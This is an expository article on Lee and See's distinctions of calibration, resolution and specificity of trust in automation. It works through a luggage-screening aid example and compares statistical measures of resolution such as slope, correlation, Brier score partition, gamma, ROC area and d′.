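# Resolution and specificity of trust in automation

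## Trust, reliance and the capability of automation

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine or program they depend on. Psychologists and engineers study it because people sometimes rely on automation when they should not, and sometimes refuse its help when they would have benefited from it. In *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*, Lee and See distinguished three ways in which trust can match or fail to match what an automated system can do, which they called calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is whether the level of trust is right. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the particular function and moment that matter for the task or to the system as a whole.

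Lee and See define automation as any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This includes autopilots and programs that retrieve documents. A decision aid is automation that warns, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the decision. Lee and See adopt a scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in which automation can acquire information, analyse it, select a decision or carry out an action. A decision aid may do any of these except carry out the action.

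How people learn what a system is capable of depends partly on whether they can observe it when they aren't relying on it. Someone who ignores a program that marks possible targets on a screen can still see its marks and compare them with the raw image. An operator who runs a pump by hand can't check the automatic controller this way, because the controller does nothing observable during manual operation.

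### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help to achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or an automated system. People have no occasion to trust or distrust a system they do not depend on, and they would hardly need to trust one if they fully understood it and could check every output. Lee and See therefore expect trust to matter most with complex, imperfect automation in changing conditions, where nobody can work through all the options.

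Earlier writers disagreed about what kind of thing trust is. In 1967 the psychologist Julian Rotter treated it as an expectancy that one can rely on another's word or promise. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which Lee and See describe as the most widely used definition. Others, including Morton Deutsch, treated trust as the vulnerable position that results from a person's own behaviour.

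Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Suppose an operator believes that a controller has kept a tank at the right temperature for a month. She comes to feel that she can count on the controller, and this attitude is trust. She then intends to leave the controller running overnight, and if she does, that behaviour is reliance. With a decision aid, reliance means following the aid's advice.

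These steps are kept separate because other things besides trust influence what people do. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also matter. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators tended to use manual control when they had little trust in the automation and high confidence in themselves, and the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid by Kantowitz and colleagues, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident in their own knowledge, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Liu, Fuld and Wickens reported in 1993 that people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed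 exactly as well as they did.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, so relying on an aid doesn't automatically count as trust, as it would if trust were defined as behaviour. Similarly, a person who switches an aid off may distrust it, or may simply be busy or self-assured, and the action alone doesn't show which. The drawback of this definition is that nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers have to ask people about it, usually with rating scales.

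People tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they do not. Reliance also affects trust, because people often find out whether a system works by using it. Lee and See describe a loop in which an operator who starts out slightly more trusting than a colleague may use the automation, see it perform well and trust it more. The colleague, who stays with manual control, sees little of what the automation can do and may come to trust it less. Lee and See suggest that this loop explains some of the large differences between individuals seen in experiments.

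### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the standard names for two ways reliance goes wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, typically because the user has unknowingly violated an assumption the automation depends on. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped.

Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and by Lee and See's account the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also cite the crash of an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control. Their example of disuse comes from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of workplaces that were adopting computers, in which some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their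 potential benefit. Zuboff also quoted a process operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire in the furnace, and who felt uncomfortable without those signs. Someone who had lost those cues and had not yet learned to read the new system might understandably prefer to work without it.

Laboratory experiments have reproduced something like the ship's case. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing several other tasks were poor at detecting its failures, whereas people in an earlier study by Thackray and Touchstone, who only had to watch, detected almost all of them. Later experiments with very experienced pilots, and with rarer faults, gave the same result.

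People may check automation infrequently because they trust it, in which case they miss faults and their trust keeps growing. Neville Moray proposed instead that occasional glances are a sensible policy when checking takes effort and failures are rare. If he is right, a missed failure alone is weak evidence of misuse. Other bad outcomes call for the same caution, since Lee and See accept that it can be correct to rely on imperfect automation knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. The test is whether the reliance suited the system's capability, which a single outcome seldom shows.

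They also admit that they simplify reliance by treating it as a choice between engaging and disengaging automation, while many real systems have several modes and people rely on them by degrees.

### Calibrated trust, overtrust and distrust

Capability, which Lee and See also call trustworthiness, is how well the automation performs a given function under given conditions. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches that capability. The second figure in Lee and See's review shows capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated along the diagonal line, where the two match.

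Overtrust lies above the diagonal, where trust exceeds capability. For example, a user overtrusts an aid that is right 60% of the time if they treat it as right 90% of the time. Distrust lies below the diagonal, where trust falls short of capability. "Distrust" here means too little trust for the system in question, so a user who trusts a bad aid very little is well calibrated. Lee and See connect overtrust with misuse and distrust with disuse, but only as a tendency. The link could hardly be stronger, since many other things influence behaviour. An operator who overtrusts the automation but is too busy to engage it, for instance, does not misuse it.

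The graph's axes have no units. To place a person above or below the line, a researcher has to express trust and capability on a common scale, and a trust rating of 5 out of 7 has no obvious equivalent as a percentage of correct recommendations. The graph is best read as a visual definition. Its practical lesson is Lee and See's first recommendation to designers, which is to aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust.

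Resolution is how much trust changes as capability changes. It differs from calibration because a person can hold about the right level of trust on average while hardly telling good automation from bad. Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to, which may be the whole system over the long run or one function at one moment. Lee and See show resolution on the same graph as calibration, where resolution is poor if a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. The graph does not show specificity, since it has only one axis for capability and one for trust.

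For calibration, Lee and See cite the 1994 study by Lee and Moray and a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir, who had argued that trust in machines develops much as trust in people does. For resolution, they cite *Trust in Decision Aids*, a 1999 Cognitive Technologies technical report by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman. They cite no earlier source for their definition of specificity.

Usage has remained a little loose since then. In *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents*, De Visser, Cohen and colleagues (2014) proposed giving users of decision support systems "trust cues", visual displays that help them judge how far a system deserves trust. They call trust calibrated when the trustworthiness that users perceive in a system matches its actual trustworthiness. In Ajzen and Fishbein's framework, perceived trustworthiness is closer to a belief than to an attitude. The difference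 is small in most practical cases, but it can affect what an experimenter asks people to rate.

### Performance, process and purpose

Trust can match capability only if people have some information about it. In 1992, Lee and Moray identified three kinds of information that trust in automation rests on, and Lee and See build on them. Performance is what the automation does, including its record, reliability and predictability. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and the user's goals. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. A driver might base her trust in a route planner on how often its predicted travel times have been right (performance), on what she knows about how it uses traffic reports (process), or on the fact that its makers designed it for cars in cities when she is driving a lorry through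 the mountains (purpose).

Lee and See also arrived at the same three headings, performance, process and purpose, by sorting every ground of trust listed in fourteen earlier works, nearly all of them about trust between people. Of the three grounds in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, ability falls under performance, integrity under process and benevolence under purpose. The parallel with trust between people is weakest for purpose, because automation has no intentions towards its user. Lee and See answer that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and add that people may attribute motives to a machine anyway, especially if it talks.

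An experiment by Lee and Moray gives some support to the division, since participants' trust ratings evidently reflected more than one general feeling. Participants ran a pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in it on a separate scale for each of the three kinds of information. Changes in the system's performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, while the presence or absence of a fault affected the process ratings most.

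Lee and See conclude that performance, process and purpose are levels of abstraction, not stages, and that trust starts from whichever kind of information a person happens to get first. For example, someone given a new decision aid at work will often know its purpose before knowing anything about its record. Research on couples by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had suggested that trust begins with predictable behaviour, moves on to a sense that the partner is dependable and ends in faith, and Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. When Muir and Moray tested this in 1996, they found the reverse, with faith important early on, then dependability and then predictability. Their operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it do anything.

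People also infer one kind of information from another. A long run of good results suggests to them that the method is sound, and if they know the method, they can guess at results they haven't yet seen. Research on trust between people suggests that trust is fairly robust when it rests on several grounds and fragile when it rests on one, which may be why trust in automation looks stable in some studies and volatile in others.

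Some influences on trust have little to do with the automation's capability. In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, Fogg and colleagues found that a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as a listed postal address and photographs of the organisation. Such influences can easily lead to overtrust. Even accurate information may not help if users cannot understand it, and very capable automation often depends on algorithms that few of its users could follow. Lee and See therefore distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from trustable automation, whose capability people can judge. They suggest that a simpler and less capable system would sometimes be the better choice, but they offer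 this as a question for research and report no experiment that settles it.

Information about automation also differs in its level of detail. In the diagram of their whole model, Lee and See list four levels: system, function, sub-function and mode. Each kind of information can be at any of these levels. A user who knows only how often the whole system has failed cannot tell which function was at fault.

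## Resolution: how far trust follows differences in capability

Most automation works better in some conditions than in others. A program that marks weapons in X-ray images of luggage, for example, may work well on half-empty suitcases and badly on crowded ones. Resolution is how closely a user's trust follows such differences, or, in Lee and See's definition, "how precisely a judgment of trust differentiates levels of automation capability". Their figure shows poor resolution as a wide range of capability mapped onto a narrow range of trust. Its label for good resolution describes a range of capability that maps onto the same range of trust.

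The definition is about precision, meaning how reliably differences in trust reflect differences in capability, while the figure is about width, meaning whether trust moves through as many points as capability does. The two often agree, since a person whose trust hardly moves will usually have trouble telling levels of capability apart. But one user's trust may be precise and narrow, always slightly higher where the program is better, while another's may vary widely without following the program's quality. Lee and See do not discuss such cases.

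In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) paraphrase resolution as how changes in a system's capabilities change the level of trust, which leaves out precision. They also remark that researchers mostly cite Lee and See's paper for the distinctions between calibration, resolution and specificity, so the choice of paraphrase has some influence on what researchers measure.

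### Five users of one aid

Suppose the luggage program is right 60% of the time with the most crowded bags, and 70%, 80% and 90% of the time with three progressively emptier kinds. The four kinds are equally common, so the program is right 75% of the time overall. Each of its five users has a level of trust for each kind of bag. Trust is on the same percentage scale as capability, so a trust level of 70 is appropriate for a program that is right 70% of the time.

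| User | Trust where the aid is right 60% of the time | 70% | 80% | 90% | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 70.5 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 79.5 | 75 |
| D | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 90 | 80 | 75 |

User A trusts the program the right amount with every bag. User B's trust is right on average but is the same for every bag, so it has no resolution under either interpretation of the term.

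User C puts the four conditions in the right order. But C's trust rises only 3 points for every 10-point rise in capability, a slope of 0.3, so it spans 9 points while capability spans 30. C is as well resolved as A if resolution means precision, but poorly resolved if it means range.

User D trusts the program 15 points too little with every kind of bag. D still gets the order right, and D's trust rises point for point with capability, so D combines constant distrust with full resolution. This conclusion takes "the same range" in the figure to mean a range of the same width, which makes more sense than the same interval. If the phrase meant the same interval, D would lack full resolution, because D's trust runs from 45 to 75 while capability runs from 60 to 90. But resolution would then include calibration, and Lee and See would hardly have needed a separate term for resolution.

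User E's trust covers the full 30 points and the right interval, but in the wrong order. E trusts the program more with the most crowded bags than with the second most crowded, and less with the emptiest bags than with the second emptiest. E still trusts the program more in both of the better conditions than in either of the worse ones, so E orders four of the six pairs of conditions correctly. The slope of E's trust is 0.6, and so is its correlation with capability (1 would mean that trust rose in a straight line with capability, and 0 that there was no such tendency). E is as well resolved as A on the range reading, taken literally, but comes between B and C on the precision reading.

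Trust helps E decide when to count on the program only if more trust goes with more capability, and the word "levels" in the definition suggests an order. So E does not seem to differentiate the four conditions just by having a different level of trust for each, even though someone who knew E's habits could work out the kind of bag from E's trust.

A, C and D are therefore well resolved on the precision reading, and A, D and E on the range reading. Lee and See add that with low resolution, large changes in capability correspond to small changes in trust. This description is closest to the slope, which is below 1 for both C and E because C's trust is compressed and E's is out of order.

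Precision seems the more basic idea, because users who have it are easier to correct. D needs only to learn that the program is better than D thinks. C already knows which bags are harder and has to learn how much harder they are. B's trust contains no information about the bags, and raising or lowering it uniformly would not add any. Still, the range reading identifies a real weakness in C, whose differences in trust may be too small to change what C does.

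### Calibration at every level and calibration on average

If a person's trust equals the program's capability at every level, any two levels of trust differ by the same amount as the corresponding capabilities. The order and width are then both correct, so calibration at every level implies full resolution on both readings. The reverse does not hold, as D shows.

Near-perfect calibration gives a weaker guarantee. If a user's trust is always within 5 points of the luggage program's capability, it must be at least 20 points higher in the program's best condition than in its worst. But trust can still be the same in neighbouring conditions. For example, if capability is 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in the four conditions, trust of 65, 65, 85 and 85 is always within 5 points, but it does not distinguish the first condition from the second or the third from the fourth.

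A user's trust can be calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. Users A, B, C and E all have an average trust of 75, which matches the program's overall record, but their resolution ranges from complete to none. B trusts the program 15 and 5 points too much with the two more crowded kinds of bag and 5 and 15 points too little with the other two, so the errors cancel. An experimenter who asked only for an overall trust rating could not tell B from A.

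Average calibration also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the five users move to a terminal that handles only the two more crowded kinds of bag, in equal numbers. The program is now right 65% of the time. B's trust is still 75, or 10 points too high, and C's averages 72, or 7 points too high, although neither user's trust in the program on any kind of bag has changed. A remains calibrated and D remains 15 points too low, as they would with any mixture of bags. E's average is also right here, because E's errors on these two kinds of bag cancel.

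### Trust that overreacts

Trust can also change more than capability does. Imagine a sixth user, F, whose trust in the four conditions is 52.5, 67.5, 82.5 and 97.5. F's average trust is 75 and F ranks the conditions correctly, but the slope is 1.5, so F distrusts the program where it is weak and overtrusts it where it is strong.

Lee and See's figure has no label for this pattern, since it describes poor resolution only as a range of trust that is too small. F is as precise as A. If resolution is read as range, F overshoots, because the figure's standard for good resolution is an equal range, and F's trust covers 45 points while capability covers 30. F seems best described as having high resolution and poor calibration at both ends. Lee and See recommend high resolution to designers, and F is a reason not to read this as advice to make trust change as sharply as possible with capability.

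One possible source of overreaction is the weight people give to errors. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), failures of automation influence a person's trust much more strongly than successes do. A sharp reaction to one failure is a different thing from a slope above 1 across levels of capability, but a simple model connects them. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, used it to describe how people's trust in an automated threat detector developed. In the model a person keeps two running totals. Each success adds an amount *s* to the positive total, each failure adds an amount *f* to the negative total, and predicted trust is the positive total divided by the sum of both. After very many trials the starting values hardly matter. If the aid is right a proportion *r* of the time, trust then settles close to

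*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When successes and failures count equally, this equals *r*, and trust is calibrated at every level. When a failure counts twice as much as a success, trust in the luggage program settles at about 43, 54, 67 and 82 in the four conditions. Extra weight on failures would therefore produce both distrust, because all four values are below capability, and overreaction, because they span 39 points while capability spans 30.

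That follows arithmetically from the model, and experiments may not confirm it. Chung and Yang's estimates are a reason for caution, because in their largest group of participants the average weight was slightly greater for successes (2.21) than for failures (1.88).

### Differences between people

Lee and See remark that people differ in how much their trust responds to changes in the automation's capability. They cite Lee and Moray's 1994 experiments and a 2000 study by Masalonis, in which some people's trust changed substantially and other people's changed relatively little.

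Trust can change a great deal without showing good resolution, as it did for some participants in Chung and Yang's experiment. The 130 participants each searched drone photographs of 100 sites for a threat while also doing a tracking task. At every site they received a recommendation from the detector, learned afterwards whether it had been right, and then rated their trust. The researchers sorted the participants by their average trust and by how far their ratings departed from the model's predictions. The ratings of 91 people followed the model closely. Another 25, whom the researchers call disbelievers, had consistently low trust. The remaining 14, the oscillators, had trust that fluctuated dramatically, and much of the change had little to do with the detector's record. Their typical departure from the model was about four times that of the largest group.

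Lee and See suggest that highly trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, both when automation is very capable and when it is not. This could explain why some people's trust responds more than others'. The idea conflicts with the common picture of the trusting person as gullible, and Lee and See present it as a possibility that deserves investigation.

Lee and See base this conjecture largely on research on trust between people. Gurtman found in 1992 that highly trusting people were no more gullible than others. In a 1996 study, Kikuchi and colleagues found that people with a high propensity to trust were better at predicting whether others were trustworthy, which is close to resolution in the precision sense. For automation, Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure how complacent people tend to be about automation.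 When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers only 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. This supports the conjecture only indirectly, because detecting failures is a behaviour rather than a measure of trust, and because constant reliability meant there was no change in capability for trust to follow.

Pop's thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation* (2013), tested the idea more directly. In it, 176 participants searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an aid whose reliability varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in the aid's reliability, whether it rose or fell. A journal article with the same title (2014) reports the same result for 225 participants. The two are versions of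 one test, so the article adds less support than an independent replication would.

Greater sensitivity to changes in reliability concerns resolution, and mainly range, although both titles use the word "calibration". It does not by itself show that the optimistic participants had the right level of trust, since F is more sensitive than A but less well calibrated.

Pop traced the difference to how participants explained the aid's errors. People with high expectations tended to blame the situation, and others tended to blame the automation. An experiment supported this explanation. When the researchers manipulated what participants took to be the cause of the errors, the difference between people with high and low expectations disappeared. These explanations could also affect resolution. A screener who blames a missed weapon on a crowded bag can trust the program less with crowded bags and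 keep trusting it with the rest. If she decides that the program is bad, she is likely to trust it less with every bag, and her trust becomes uniformly low. Blaming the situation also carries a risk, because sometimes the program is at fault with every kind of bag.

These results concern people's expectations of automation, which are narrower than a general propensity to trust. Chung and Yang measured both before their experiment. Propensity to trust differed only marginally between their three groups. Expectations differed more clearly, and the disbelievers expected less of automation than either the people who followed the model or the oscillators. This partly fits the conjecture, because low expectations went with trust that stayed low, but high expectations went with both erratic and orderly trust. The detector's reliability was also fixed throughout each participant's session, at a level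 between 62% and 70%, so the experiment could not show whose trust would have followed a real change in capability.

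## Measuring resolution

To measure resolution, a researcher needs people's trust in an aid and independent evidence of how good the aid is, in at least two conditions. Experimenters often decide in advance how often the aid will be right, as in most of the 96 papers surveyed in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023). *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* had no measure of the system's performance and asked users to judge whether their trust matched it. Such self-assessment cannot reveal resolution, because User B from the luggage example, who trusts the program equally with every kind of bag, could sincerely report that 75 is the right level.

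The most common method in the survey is to compare average trust between people who used a more reliable system and people who used a less reliable one. A difference shows that people trust the better system more, but not that they trust either system the right amount. Wischnewski and colleagues consider this a significant limitation for research on calibration. This limitation matters less for resolution, which concerns only differences, and many experiments published as studies of calibration are evidence about resolution.

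The comparison has another weakness if each person sees only one version of the system, as in the 49 papers that used purely between-subjects designs. Suppose half the participants resemble user A, whose trust always equals capability, and half resemble user B. Average trust will then rise by 5 points for every 10 points of capability, although no individual's trust rises at that rate.

### Slope and correlation

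When the same person rates their trust at several levels of capability, the researcher can fit a straight line to that person's ratings. Let *c* be the difference between capability at one level and average capability, and let *t* be the same difference for trust. With sums taken over the levels,

slope = Σ*ct* / Σ*c*²

correlation = Σ*ct* / √(Σ*c*² × Σ*t*²).

The slope is how many points trust rises for each point of capability. The correlation measures how closely the levels of trust follow a straight line, whatever its steepness. For user E, whose trust is out of order, the values of *c* are −15, −5, 5 and 15 and the values of *t* are −5, −15, 15 and 5. Each product is 75, so Σ*ct* is 300. Σ*c*² and Σ*t*² are both 500, so the slope and the correlation are both 0.6.

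A simple identity connects them:

slope = correlation × (spread of trust / spread of capability),

where spread means standard deviation. The slope therefore combines the two readings of resolution. Correlation is close to precision, and the ratio of spreads is close to range.

| User | Correlation | Ratio of spreads | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (calibrated at every level) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (same trust everywhere) | undefined | 0 | 0 |
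| C (compressed) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D (15 points too low) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E (out of order) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| F (overreacting) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A slope is ambiguous on its own. E's slope of 0.6 could also belong to someone whose trust rises by exactly 6 points for every 10. The correlation distinguishes these two people but is the same for A, C and F, so it makes sense to report both measures.

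D's constant distrust affects neither measure, because both use only differences from the average. Wischnewski and colleagues cite eleven papers that used correlations, and they describe a larger correlation as better calibration, but D is a counterexample to that.

Researchers should also calculate a separate correlation for each person, then average the correlations. A and D each have a correlation of 1, but pooling their eight levels of trust lowers the correlation to 0.83. The drop comes entirely from D's lower average trust, which is unrelated to resolution.

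### Trust as a forecast

If a person's trust is a probability, a researcher can treat it as a forecast that the aid's next recommendation will be right. Meteorologists score probability forecasts by their average squared error, known as the Brier score after a 1950 article by Glenn Brier. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to divide this score into three parts, one of which he called resolution. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, set out the method and applied it to people's confidence in their own judgements, and the same algebra applies to trust in an aid.

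Let *p* be the user's trust in a recommendation, written as a probability, and let *o* be 1 if the recommendation is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier score = mean of (*p* − *o*)²,

and a lower score is better. The researcher next sorts the recommendations into groups according to how much the user trusted them. Let *q* be the proportion of right recommendations within a group and *m* the proportion overall. Murphy's partition is

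Brier score = mean of (*p* − *q*)² − mean of (*q* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*).

The first term measures calibration. It is zero if the aid's percentage of correct recommendations matches the user's trust at every level, for example if the aid is right on 70% of the occasions when trust was 70. The subtracted term is resolution, which is large if the aid's accuracy varies widely across levels of trust. The remaining term is uncertainty, which depends only on the aid. For the luggage program it is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875.

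User C's trust differs from the program's reliability by 10.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 10.5 points in the four conditions. C's calibration term is therefore the mean of 0.105², 0.035², 0.035² and 0.105², which is 0.006125. The program's reliability differs from its overall record by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, so the resolution term is 0.0125. The same steps for the other users give these results:

| User | Calibration term | Resolution term | Brier score |
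|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.175 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0.006125 | 0.0125 | 0.181125 |
| D | 0.0225 | 0.0125 | 0.1975 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.185 |

B has only one level of trust, so all the recommendations fall into one group, and the program is right on 75% of them. B has perfect calibration but zero resolution. D has the worst score, worse even than B's, because a constant error of 15 points hurts the score more than knowledge of the bags improves it.

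C's resolution term is as large as A's. C's levels of trust lie close together, but the researcher uses them only to sort recommendations into groups, so the distance between them has no effect on *q*. C's narrow range of trust therefore affects only the calibration term. Forecasters mean something different by resolution than Lee and See do in their figure, where poor resolution means a narrow range of trust.

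The partition measures how much someone who knew the user's habits could learn from the user's trust about the aid's chance of being right. That person could identify the kind of bag from E's trust as surely as from A's. Because the partition ignores order, E also gets the full 0.0125, so it does not quite measure precision either.

A researcher who wants compression to count against resolution can group the recommendations by the aid's reliability instead of by the user's trust. If *r* is the aid's reliability in a condition, the Brier score is then the mean of *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.175 for every user of the luggage program, plus the mean squared gap between trust and reliability. Ordinary regression algebra divides this gap further:

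mean squared gap = (average error)² + (1 − slope)² × *V* + scatter.

*V* is the variance of the aid's reliability across conditions (0.0125 here). Scatter is the mean squared distance of the user's trust from the fitted line.

| User | From average error | From slope | From scatter | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| C | 0 | 0.006125 | 0 | 0.006125 |
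| D | 0.0225 | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| E | 0 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.01 |

B and C now both lose points because their trust is compressed, completely for B and partly for C. F, whose slope is 1.5, would lose 0.003125 in the same column. This arrangement is closer to Lee and See's figure, and the Brier scores are unchanged.

Murphy's resolution term cannot exceed the uncertainty term. Baranski and Petrusic report that resolution scores above 0.10 are rare, though they recommend no target. They also describe a normalised index that divides resolution by uncertainty. For A the index is 0.0125 / 0.1875, or about 7%. A knows exactly how reliable the program is with each kind of bag, but this accounts for only a small part of the uncertainty about whether the program is right. To score higher, A would have to tell right recommendations from wrong ones among bags of the same kind.

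Baranski and Petrusic found that calibration and resolution can change separately. Their participants made perceptual comparisons, such as judging which of two lines was further from a central marker, and rated their confidence. When participants learned after each difficult judgement whether they had been right, their resolution improved but their calibration did not. They were rating confidence in their own judgement, so the result may not carry over to trust in an aid.

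### Ranks and signal detection

Rank measures use only the order of a person's ratings. One of them, gamma, compares every pair of conditions. A pair is correct if the person trusts the aid more in the condition where it is more reliable, and reversed if the person trusts it less there. Then

gamma = (correct pairs − reversed pairs) / (correct pairs + reversed pairs).

Four conditions make six pairs. A, C, D and F order all six correctly, so their gamma is 1. E orders four correctly and reverses two, which gives 1/3. Gamma is undefined for B, whose pairs are all ties.

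Another rank measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC area). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right recommendation received more trust than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. At 0.5, trust does not separate right from wrong recommendations at all, and at 1 it separates them perfectly. With the luggage program, the area is 0.67 for A, C and D, 0.60 for E and 0.50 for B. ROC area therefore agrees with the precision reading of resolution. Unlike Murphy's resolution term, it places E between C and B, as the precision reading does.

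Signal detection theory provides a related measure called *d′* (pronounced "d prime"). Psychologists use it to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give a particular answer. Applied to trust, it requires a cut-off, such as a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the formula is

*d′* = *z*(share of high ratings in the better condition) − *z*(share of high ratings in the worse condition).

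Here *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Suppose a screener rates 80% of the program's recommendations at 7 or higher on the emptiest bags and 30% on the most crowded ones. Her *d′* is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.4. A colleague rates 93% and 54% at 7 or higher, and his *d′* is also about 1.4. He gives more high ratings in both conditions but distinguishes the conditions no better than she does. The calculation assumes that ratings follow a normal curve with the same spread in both conditions, which is only roughly true of a ten-point scale.

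The same question arises about an AI system's confidence in its own answers. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that people will need to know how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Signal detection also shows why precision and range are harder to separate in practice than in the luggage table. The table gives each user a fixed level of trust per condition, but real ratings vary from one moment to the next. Suppose A's and C's ratings both scatter around those levels with a standard deviation of 10 points. A's trust is 30 points higher in the best condition than in the worst, so *d′* is 3. C's is 9 points higher, so *d′* is 0.9. If the researcher draws one rating from each of these two conditions, A's two ratings will be in the right order about 98% of the time and C's about 74%. Compression therefore reduces C's precision too,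 unless C's ratings vary less than A's.

### The unit problem

The luggage example puts trust and capability on one percentage scale. Most experiments cannot do this, because a trust rating of 7 out of 10 does not mean that the person thinks the aid is right 70% of the time. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, a study of people supervising automated systems, acknowledges that users' scale of trust differs from the measure of the system's capability. Its model represents trust as the expected value of a beta distribution, so trust lies between 0 and 1, as capability does. However, the trust value is not necessarily a probability that the system is right.

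How a trust score is converted to a percentage can decide whether people appear to overtrust an aid. For *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a study of explainable AI, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to assess a program that classifies skin lesions. After using it, participants scored an average of 3.89 on a five-point trust questionnaire. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, this is 72% of the way from the lowest score to the highest, but 78% of the highest score. For an aid that is right 75% of the time, the lower figure would look like distrust and the higher one like overtrust.

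Differences in ratings are easier to use. If an aid becomes more reliable and a person's rating rises from 5 to 7, trust has moved in the right direction, whatever a 7 means. The measures of resolution depend on units to different degrees:

- Gamma, ROC area and *d′* with a fixed cut-off need only the order of the ratings. They stay the same if a researcher stretches or squeezes parts of the scale.
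- Correlation needs the steps of the rating scale to be equal, so that going from 5 to 6 means as much as going from 8 to 9. It does not need a common unit with capability.
- The slope can compare people who used the same rating scale. Without a common unit, though, a slope of 1 no longer marks full resolution, and nobody can say whether a person is more like C or more like F.
- Murphy's calibration term needs trust to be a probability. His resolution term does not, because it uses ratings only as labels for groups.

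One way around the problem is to ask people what percentage of the aid's recommendations they think are right. The answer has the same unit as reliability, but it is a belief about the aid, not an attitude. Ventura and colleagues had participants rate their trust in each prediction and estimate its accuracy, both from 0 to 100. The two correlated at 0.87, which suggests that an accuracy estimate may be a fair substitute for a trust rating. The correlation may also reflect a tendency to set similar, adjacent sliders to similar positions.

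Researchers can also compare how much people rely on an aid with the optimal amount. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, described by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could delegate images to an aid. The experimenters calculated the best number to delegate from the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy. *Leaving money on the table* reports a similar comparison with 127 participants, in which the reliability of a diagnostic aid varied between participants. Their use of the aid fell furthest short of the optimal strategy when the aid was most reliable, because dependence on it did not increase enough with its quality. This resembles a slope below 1, but it is a slope of reliance, which depends on workload and other factors as well as trust.

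### How many levels and ratings each measure needs

Two levels of capability are enough to calculate a slope. A correlation needs at least three, because the correlation between two pairs of values is always 1 or −1 unless one of the quantities doesn't change. Testing more levels also reveals disorder. If a researcher tested E only with the most crowded and the emptiest bags, E's trust would rise from 70 to 80, and E would look like a compressed but orderly user with a slope of 0.33.

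The number of ratings depends on how noisy they are. If single ratings scatter independently with a standard deviation *s*, and a person gives *k* ratings at each level, the standard error of the slope is

*s* / √(*k* × Σ*c*²).

With a scatter of 10 points and one rating for each of the four kinds of bag, the standard error of the slope is 0.45, so a researcher could hardly tell A's slope of 1 from C's slope of 0.3. With ten ratings for each kind, the standard error falls to 0.14, which is small enough to tell them apart.

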